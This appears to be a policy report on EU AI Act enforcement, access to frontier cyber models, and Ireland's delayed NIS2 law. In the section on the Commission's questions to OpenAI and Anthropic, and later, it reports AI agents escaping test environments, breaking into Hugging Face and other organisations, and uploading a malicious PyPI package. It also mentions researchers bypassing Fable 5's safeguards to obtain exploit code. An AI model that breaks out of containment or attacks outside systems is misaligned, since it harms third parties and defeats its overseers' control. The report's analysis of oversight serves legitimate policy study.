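If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and alter the state of the system during a test. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that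 would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

These powers matter for cyber risk because customers use a model with its safeguards on. An evaluator with internal access could test what the model can do without those safeguards, as AISI does in Britain with developers' cooperation.

If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation, which could mean stronger filters against hacking requests or a smaller group of users. The article also allows it to request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. A company that fails to comply with the Commission's request can face a fine.

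Requests and evaluations take time, and a model that enables attacks can do harm in days. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm. It can block a model from the market on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act, even before it opens formal proceedings. This is probably the most useful power against a sudden cyber threat, provided the developer still controls the model.

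Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, fast-growing companies face a lower maximum relative to their current turnover. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the maximum would be €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

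Before fining a company, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or access, or for giving misleading answers, even if the company has a good defence on the main question.

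The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The office also runs a confidential channel through which developers' employees can report violations. Outsiders would struggle to detect a failed containment test or a suppressed incident report, so officials may learn more from one well-placed employee than from a long set of documents.

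### The questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries concern events that the Act's drafters probably did not foresee in detail. In the Hugging Face incident in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into a platform where developers share AI models and data. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference in August pointed to many copies of the models sharing exploits. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

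By early September Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission was using its new powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The developers were not named. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

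Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October as recipients of the AI Office's requests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI agent incidents. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she had told the Scientific Panel five days earlier that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The European Commission had convened that meeting specially to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

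On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could begin in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or accused either company of breaking the law.

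Formal proceedings would matter mainly because they can lead to a fine. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its other powers before it opens proceedings, so it could already demand more documents or inspect a model. The Commission can close proceedings without a fine, and reopen them if a company gave misleading information or did not keep its commitments.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

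Article 2(6) exempts a model that is "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on either provision, but Article 2(8) gives them a much better defence.

Pistillo, writing before the incidents, argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" make Article 2(6) narrow. He thinks it could cover a small model that researchers train with a deliberate hidden flaw to study whether safety training removes the flaw. A model being developed into a commercial product would have another purpose. The Act's preamble supports his reading because it treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

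Pistillo also draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and treats scientific research as small in scale and carried out under controlled conditions. An experiment in which agents reach another company's live network would be hard to describe as controlled. But he admits the comparison has limits. The particle physics laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. Even on a broad interpretation, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble showing that a commercial model's only purpose was research.

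Article 2(8) contains no such restriction. It covers "any" testing before release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission's guidance, *Scope and objectives*, lists these activities as exempt. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. If he is right, the Act did not require OpenAI to report to the AI Office, even though its agent had broken into a real company.

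A practical argument also supports this reading. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, which sometimes means encouraging it to attack something. If regulators punish them for what happens in tests, developers may run fewer tests or make them less realistic.

Those who think the Act applies can point out that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling one of the two models in the EU, it had to assess and mitigate that model's systemic risks, and it could not easily treat a later experiment as testing before release. The same applies to Anthropic. The Commission therefore needs to establish which models were involved and when each first became available in the EU.

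There is a stronger argument if the models were new. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code tells developers to assess them before release. Once a company puts the model on the EU market, the Commission can ask whether it assessed those risks properly. A breakout during testing would be evidence that it did not. Bloomberg's sources took a similar view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the test itself remains exempt, but a company that later sells the model has to account for how it managed the danger.

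The Act might also apply if the agents were already doing useful work for the company rather than being tested. Pistillo argues that it can apply when a developer uses a model internally, because the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment. According to the preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are excepted, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so an American company running an agent on American servers could argue that it had not done so.

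Under the final sentence of Article 2(8), "testing in real world conditions" is not exempt, but this probably does not help the Commission. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer arranges outside the laboratory to gather data. Although the agents reached the real world, neither company had arranged to test its model on the organisations it attacked.

The exemption probably protects the tests, so the Commission has a better case if it concentrates on how the companies assessed the risks of models they sold. The Commission cannot settle the matter by publishing its own interpretation. It enforces the Act on the basis of its guidelines, but it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

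OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August, when it gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. The Commission could reply that leaving a poor risk assessment uncorrected was a continuing failure. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period begins only when the conduct stops.

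An exemption from the AI Act would not give the companies general immunity. Article 2(8) requires developers to obey other EU law, including data protection law, while they test. The victims can also sue. But criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if nobody had told the agent to break in.

### Old models, downloaded models and attackers

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission. The delay makes little difference to the strongest models, because developers replace them quickly. Mythos Preview and every model that AISI has reported completing its ranges came out after the August 2025 cut-off. Older models could still help a criminal write phishing messages, but attackers can now download much better models.

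Open-weight models are a bigger problem. Article 55 does not exempt them, so their developers must also assess cyber risk if the model is in the systemic-risk category. The best time to influence these developers is before release. A recall may remove a model from official download pages, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer cannot monitor those copies or repair their safeguards. For example, if the Commission decided that Kimi K3.1 Pro was too dangerous, it could act against the EU business of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, but it could do little about an attacker who already had the model.

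A developer can also avoid these duties by not putting a model on the EU market. European defenders might then be unable to use the model, while an attacker elsewhere could still use it against an Irish hospital. The Commission could worsen this problem by enforcing the Act so strictly that developers withhold their best models from Europe. If it enforces the Act leniently, though, a developer may release a model before dealing with the risk.

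Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An intelligence service could therefore build a hacking agent without meeting the Act's requirements. A company that sells the same system for civilian use must still comply, so OpenAI could not avoid its duties for a commercial model by also supplying it to a defence ministry.

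Article 55 places no duties on attackers, so the Act can affect a ransomware gang only through the company that supplies its model. If that company runs the model on its own servers, it can look for suspicious use, close accounts and pass evidence to the police. Virkkunen's questions about monitoring matter because the UK NCSC has found attackers using illicitly resold access to commercial models. The AI Office can press a developer to find and stop the resellers, although some of the resellers' customers will then switch to a model they can run themselves.

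## Can European authorities test and use the strongest models?

European authorities can test some of the strongest models, but only those that American companies agree to share. ENISA has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 since September 2026 and also has access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. There is no public evidence that Ireland's NCSC has access to any Mythos model. The Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but only to check whether the developer is obeying the law. That power does not give hospitals or water companies the right to use the model on their own systems.

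### How ENISA got an offer

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it shared the model with roughly 50 organisations through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the early members were American companies, banks and government agencies, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though Britain's AISI could test the model too. The Irish NCSC said at the time that Mythos Preview was "currently unavailable for independent testing".

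By mid-May the EU had access to a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Raconteur called "the next best thing". GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and it passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks. Frank Elderson, a board member of the European Central Bank, told banks waiting for Mythos that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction".

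In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, to get ENISA access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. The first members had already used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000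 serious flaws.

In early June, an ENISA official confirmed that Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model but that the agency did not have it yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU still had to set up safeguards for using it. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source who said the two sides were negotiating terms for "secure access". The US government cut off access for everyone before they finished.

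### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing members. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

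The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the Chinese Kimi series. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. But if its tests were sound, the order denied Europeans a strong model and took little capability away from attackers.

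The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Glasswing's international members had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the US government.

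Using another American supplier might not have avoided the problem. The US also imposed and then withdrew restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

### Which version ENISA could use, and when

Several accounts say ENISA had Mythos by early summer. In mid-June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations Anthropic had shared the model with. In July, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported that ENISA had gained "restricted access" through Glasswing. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions only an agreement in early June to give the agency Mythos 5.

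The first two accounts probably mistook the agreement for working access. An ENISA official had denied having access in early June. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), by the reporter who wrote the July article, also treated this access as new. ENISA may have had limited use of Mythos Preview over the summer, but no official has said so.

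ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said AISI did not have that version either. The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's copy. If that copy refuses some requests, ENISA's tests may understate what Mythos 5 could do for an attacker who had removed the safeguards.

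The US export controls explain only part of the three-month delay, because they lasted less than three weeks. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model. They had reason to be careful, as the day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

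OpenAI was much quicker. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which never put Mythos 5 on general release and so had more conditions to settle. But the EU lost most of its head start because of the delay. Two months after the Mythos 5 announcement, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in some of AISI's tests.

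### Does the Irish NCSC have access?

The NCSC has not said publicly that it has joined Glasswing. A Financial Times list of countries in the June expansion included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, but not Ireland, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Ireland could still be included, because the list named 14 countries and Anthropic said there were more than 15. The NCSC could also have access under a confidential agreement.

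Irish public bodies could buy Fable 5, but it would not be an equal substitute for Mythos 5. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help an attacker. Anthropic set them to block even requests that could be defensive, such as finding vulnerabilities, and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. An Irish department looking for vulnerabilities in its own website might therefore get help from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The department could not use ENISA's access to Mythos 5, although ENISA can share what it learns.

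### The Commission's Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July, a week after the US lifted its controls. The plan is a policy paper and creates no new legal duties, and Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record.

The plan groups nine "key actions" under three "pillars". The first is about access to frontier models and ways of testing them, the second about preparing organisations for AI-assisted attacks and fixing flaws faster, and the third about developing European AI.

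### A blueprint for access

The European Commission's main answer to the access problem is the European Blueprint for structured access, which it has promised by the end of 2026. Structured access means releasing a model to selected, vetted users under conditions, as Anthropic does through Glasswing. The Commission accepts that there may be good safety reasons for this, but complains that developers often do not explain how they choose users. An Irish electricity company, for example, may not know how to apply or what precautions would satisfy a developer.

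The Commission and ENISA intend the Blueprint to cover EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It would explain how to identify suitable organisations of each type and what a developer should consider before giving them access. It would also set security criteria, since a criminal who broke into a badly protected organisation's account could use the restricted model. With a common procedure, organisations would not each have to negotiate alone. Developers would tell European bodies early about planned access programmes, and organisations that already had a model would share what they learned.

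Suppose the NCSC wanted a restricted model to examine the software behind a public service. Under the Blueprint, it could show the developer that it was an eligible national authority and met the security criteria. The developer would already know the criteria, so it could decide faster, but it could still refuse because the Blueprint is only guidance.

Developers have some reason to cooperate, since following the Blueprint could help them show under the Code of Practice that they take cyber risk seriously. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) warns that if European and American procedures differ too much, developers will face several sets of rules and defenders may wait longer. G7 leaders discussed a common "trusted partners" framework in June, but had announced no concrete progress when the centre wrote in July.

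The Blueprint is also supposed to include contingency measures in case a developer or foreign government restricts or withdraws a model, but the Commission has not yet said what these would be. It could advise organisations to keep a second supplier ready and to find out in advance which tasks an open-weight model could take over. But guidance could not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the American order.

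The Commission has also promised to explore joint procurement, in which several member states buy access together, but it has not committed to it. Ireland might benefit more than France or Germany, because a small country has little bargaining power alone. A joint contract would be just as vulnerable to an export ban as an individual one.

### Testing for defence and evaluating for danger

Organisations that obtain a restricted model still have to find out whether it helps them. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, have promised a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to try models on tasks such as finding flaws, repairing them and responding to incidents. The platform will include simulated networks, similar to AISI's, so that mistakes do not affect real services. ENISA and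 its partners plan to adapt existing simulations and build new ones only for sectors that have none.

Participants will have to bring their own tools, pay their own costs and use their own access keys, the credentials that let a customer use a developer's model. The platform therefore solves a different problem from the Blueprint. If the NCSC has no access to Mythos 5, joining the platform will not change that, though the NCSC could test any other model it had bought or downloaded.

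In a separate project, the European Commission intends in 2027 to support an "EU evaluation capacity" that would assess how dangerous models are and how well developers' safeguards work. The evaluators would examine cyber risk and possibly other risks, such as biological ones. Their findings would help developers follow the Code of Practice and give the EU AI Office early warning of new dangers, but the evaluators could not certify that a model complied with the AI Act. The Commission will also propose criteria for who is qualified to do this work.

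These projects need different tests, because a defender and an attacker need different things from a model. Suppose a hospital's booking software has 50 vulnerabilities, and a model reports 200 suspected flaws, of which 40 are real:

- share of real flaws found (recall) = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
- share of reports that are correct (precision) = 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

If the hospital's staff need two hours to dismiss each false report, dismissing all 160 will take them 320 hours. They also need to know whether the model's repairs would break the booking system. They might decide that a less capable model with fewer false reports is more useful.

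An attacker cares much less about false alarms, because a failed exploit may have almost no consequences and one success may be enough. Evaluators testing how dangerous a model is therefore have experts try to get the most harmful behaviour they can out of it, with and without its safeguards. A model could be too unreliable for the hospital and still be dangerous. Strict safeguards can also make a model safer for the public but less useful to a defender, as with Fable 5.

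ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, which suggests that it is mainly testing how useful the model is. But Abdullahi points out in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (2026) that European officials can also now examine the model themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's assessments.

The new evaluators may struggle to win developers' trust. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with AISI because it has no regulatory power. Developers that follow the Code must send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, so a company that shared an unreleased model with an EU evaluator could be giving the regulator evidence against itself. The Commission could reduce this concern by agreeing clear rules on what evaluators may pass on, but if the rules were too generous to developers, the AI Office would learn little.

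### Building European models

The Commission wants Europe to depend less on other countries' decisions in the long run. Under the third pillar, it has promised a Grand Challenge, a competition to develop AI that helps security teams repair flaws, and training in AI tools for cybersecurity staff. It also aims, with the member states, to open AI Factories (EU-supported computing centres) to organisations that want to run models for cyber defence. An organisation could then run an open-weight model on European hardware that no American company controls.

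Building a European frontier model is a much larger project. The Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, using the EU's public supercomputers. It is also funding a network of research laboratories and working with France and Germany on a joint programme to attract researchers and support new companies. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would give frontier projects priority in using EU computing resources.

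The sums in the Action Plan are small compared with the "hundreds of billions" of euros that the European Commission says frontier AI will need. The Commission says public money can cover only part of this. It points to about €200 million for AI cybersecurity research under the current EU budget, and plans to invest €100 million in defence technology companies, including some in cyber and AI. Neither sum is meant to pay for training a frontier model, and together they equal only 0.15% of €200 billion, the lowest reasonable reading of "hundreds of billions".

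The Record compares these sums with the roughly $125 billion that Meta was expected to invest in 2026. At that rate, Meta would spend €300 million in about a day. The comparison leaves out the supercomputer time for EUROPA and member states' own spending, but including these would probably not close much of the gap.

The Commission hopes private investors will provide most of the money. In June it began consulting member states and the European Investment Bank Group about a proposed fund that would buy large stakes in strategic technology companies alongside private investors.

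A European model would not guarantee independence if it ran on American computers. According to The Record, European companies' share of the European cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15%, and three non-European companies hold more than 70%. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in July that Europe depends more on this infrastructure than on the models themselves.

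Many of the plan's promises are due at the end of December 2026. Techzine reported in September that the Blueprint and the testing platform were still in preparation.

| Promise | Owner | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 | In preparation at last report, in September |
| Joint procurement of access | Commission and member states | None | An idea to explore |
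| Secure testing platform | ENISA and Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | In preparation at last report, in September |
| EU evaluation capacity | Commission | 2027 | Promised, not yet due |
| Grand Challenge on repairing flaws | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA | End of 2026 | Promised, not yet due |
| Computing time for cyber defence | Commission and member states | None | An aim |
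| Training for cybersecurity staff | Commission, member states and industry | End of 2026 | Promised, not yet due |
| European open-source frontier model | EUROPA consortium | None in the plan | Commission has chosen the consortium |
| Fund for large technology investments | Commission, with member states and the European Investment Bank Group | None | Consultation began in June |

### European control, allied models or open ones?

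The events of June are the best argument for European control. A foreign government took a model away from every European user overnight, over a dispute they had no part in. The European Commission warns that without its own models and infrastructure Europe will remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere". *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, also urges the EU to depend less on American frontier models and to invest in AI defences.

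After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. European authorities may therefore learn what a new model can do only after American agencies have had time to prepare.

But Britain has shown that a government can get early access to a model without building it. AISI tested Mythos Preview months before ENISA received Mythos 5, helped by its technical expertise and developers' willingness to work with it. The EU could build similar expertise for far less than hundreds of billions of euros. That expertise would not protect the EU from another export ban, which would also apply to British officials. However, the June ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's older models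 available. Security alone would justify the cost of a European frontier model only if Europe expected much longer interruptions.

Open-weight models offer more protection against a sudden ban, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. They are also useful now, since the best of them trail the best closed models by only months, and CERT-EU already relies on publicly available models to search for flaws. Attackers can download the same models, but defenders can give the models source code and network plans that outsiders usually lack.

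Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, which creates another kind of dependence. Their developers could stop publishing new versions, and a government department would need to check that a model did not write hidden flaws into code. Running a very large model also requires expensive hardware and people who know how to maintain it. The AI Factories could help with the hardware if the Commission and the member states provide access.

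A European frontier model is too far off to matter to an Irish department choosing tools now. The department would be better prepared for another ban if it had a commercial model for everyday work and an open one that it had already tested on hardware it controls. It would lose some capability during a ban but could keep looking for flaws. The case for spending hundreds of billions on a European model would become stronger if American restrictions lasted for months, or if the best open models fell much further behind.

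## Which laws has Ireland still to pass?

Ireland still has to pass the National Cyber Security Bill, which would write NIS2 into Irish law and give the NCSC statutory powers. The Cabinet approved the bill's publication at the start of December 2026, more than two years after the EU's deadline. For now, Irish government departments have no statutory duty to meet NIS2's security standards or to report an attack within 24 hours. Ireland has passed the law it needs to enforce the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the Act's rules on AI in critical infrastructure until December 2027.

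### Which organisations NIS2 covers

An organisation's sector and size usually determine whether NIS2 covers it. The directive lists 11 highly critical sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and public administration, and seven others, such as food, waste and some manufacturing. In these sectors it covers organisations with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It also covers central government departments, and companies that are a country's only supplier of an essential service, whatever their size.

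In the food sector, NIS2 covers wholesalers and industrial producers. Musgrave, which supplies the SuperValu shops whose fridges failed in November, would probably have duties under it, but an independently owned SuperValu shop probably would not. Each member state decides whether NIS2 covers its local authorities. Courts, parliaments and central banks do not count as public administration, and NIS2 exempts public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement.

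The directive divides the organisations it covers into "essential" and "important" ones. Both have the same security duties, but regulators watch the essential ones more closely and can impose larger fines on them.

| | Essential | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Typical members | Large organisations in the 11 highly critical sectors; central government | Medium-sized organisations in those sectors; medium and large ones in the other seven |
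| Supervision | Regulators can inspect and audit at any time | Regulators step in when they have signs of a breach |
| Maximum fine for a company | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A large organisation here has at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most big hospitals would qualify on staff numbers alone.

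### Security measures and the people who answer for them

Article 21 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. They must take account of the state of the art, the cost, and how much harm an incident could do. Every organisation must cover at least ten subjects:

- risk analysis and security policies
- handling of incidents
- backups, recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
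- secure purchasing, development and maintenance, including the handling of vulnerabilities
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic security habits and staff training
- encryption
- staff vetting, access rights and an inventory of equipment
- multi-factor login and secure communications

In 2021, the HSE would have failed several of these requirements. But NIS2 sets no deadline for installing a patch. A hospital could follow a written policy of patching once a month and still be open to exploits that attackers build within days. Regulators could address this without changing the directive by treating faster patching as part of the state of the art.

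Article 20 addresses another of the HSE's weaknesses, its lack of a senior person responsible for cybersecurity. As Matheson notes, an organisation's management body must approve and oversee the security measures, and its members can be liable if the organisation breaks these rules. They must also take training. In serious cases a regulator can seek to suspend the chief executive of an essential company from managing it until the company corrects the fault.

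The directive is more lenient towards public bodies. The power to suspend a chief executive does not apply to them, and national rules on officials' liability are unchanged. Each state also decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, and how much. A fine on a hospital may do little good, because it takes money from the budget that should pay for repairs. Without fines, though, a regulator has to rely on orders, publicity and pressure from ministers.

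### The reporting deadlines

An organisation must report an incident if it is significant, meaning that it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to other people. Suppose a hospital discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that ransomware is spreading through its network:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday (24 hours), it must send an early warning to the national CSIRT or its regulator.
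- By 9 a.m. on Thursday (72 hours), it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and effects.
- Within one month of that notification, it must send a final report on the likely cause and what it has done. If the attack is still going on, it sends a progress report and finishes the final one later.

The CSIRT should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the hospital wants it. The warning can be short, so doctors and technicians need not stop work to write a report. Notice on the first day helps other hospitals most if attackers are using AI to try the same flaw on all of them.

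The early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. An incident caused by a stray AI agent would be as hard to classify here as under the NCSC's emergency plan, and the organisation would have only a day to decide. As under the AI Act's Code of Practice, the deadline runs only from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

### More than two years late

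Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In August 2024, seven weeks before the deadline, Ireland published a draft scheme, an outline that ministers use to consult before lawyers write the full bill. A general election followed in November, and in 2025 the NCSC moved from the department responsible for communications to the Department of Justice. The Oireachtas justice committee was still hearing witnesses on the draft in November 2025.

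Matheson's *New National Cyber Risk Assessment and SME Cyber Resilience Report Published* gave early 2026 as the expected date for transposition. The government put the bill on its priority list for publication that spring. *Summer Government Legislation Programme 26* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, shows the bill on the list again, along with 37 others.

The Commission started proceedings in November 2024 against 23 states that were late in writing NIS2 into national law, and sent a formal warning in May 2025 to the 19 that were still late. Ireland was in both groups. On 8 July 2026, a week after Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reported that the Commission was taking the country to court. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reported that France,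 Spain and the Netherlands faced the same action.

The Court of Justice can order a state that misses a directive's deadline to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The Irish Times' August article *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) indicates the possible cost, drawing on the professional services firm Aon. Passing the bill before the judgment would remove the reason for a daily penalty, but Ireland might still owe the lump sum. In 2020 the court ordered it to pay €2 million for transposing an anti-money-laundering directive late, even though Ireland had passed the necessary law by then. Both amounts are small compared with the direct cost of the 2021 attack on the HSE, so the risk of another such attack is a stronger reason to hurry than the likely fine.

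As of early December 2026, the government has approved the cybersecurity bill, but it is not yet law. Both houses of the Oireachtas must pass it and the President must sign it, which is unlikely to happen before 2027 because of the Christmas recess. The government's AI bill moved quickly, from publication in June to signature in July, but the cybersecurity bill contains surveillance powers that members will probably want to examine more closely.

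### What the bill would change

The bill would establish the NCSC in law under the name An Lárionad Náisiúnta Cibearshlándála. According to Irish Legal News, the centre's main powers would be to assess the threats to an organisation with its consent, deploy sensors to detect attacks, and share threat information. It would also become the national authority for cybersecurity certification and the official contact for the Commission and other states.

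A sensor is a device or program that monitors network traffic for signs of intrusion, such as a hospital computer contacting a server that a ransomware gang is known to use. At the HSE in 2021, a well-placed sensor could have given a second warning to people who knew what it meant. Sensors on ten networks can show that one attacker is trying all of them, which no single organisation would see. Early detection becomes more useful as attacks speed up.

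Dividing supervision among twelve sector authorities helps because a transport or energy regulator already knows its companies and which failures would do the most harm. But cybersecurity specialists are scarce, and small regulators will have to compete for them with each other, the NCSC and private employers. If they can't hire enough, they may check that a company has the right documents without testing whether its defences work. The NCSC could reduce this risk by lending staff or writing a common inspection method.

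### Objections to the surveillance powers

Two civil liberties groups, Digital Rights Ireland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, appeared before the justice committee on 25 November 2025. The Law Society Gazette's *Concerns on ‘bulk collection’ of data in bill* (2025) reported that they thought parts of the draft went beyond NIS2 and could affect privacy and data protection rights. A sensor that scans for attacks also picks up ordinary communications. Even without reading messages, it may record which patient contacted which clinic, or which official contacted a journalist.

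A lawyer at the firm Philip Lee who also gave evidence agreed that the draft was unusually broad. The firm's *Recent observations on the National Cyber Security Bill 2024 & NIS2* (2025) accepts that much of the draft followed the directive's minimum standards, but says several parts made policy choices that "extend far beyond the Directive's baseline".

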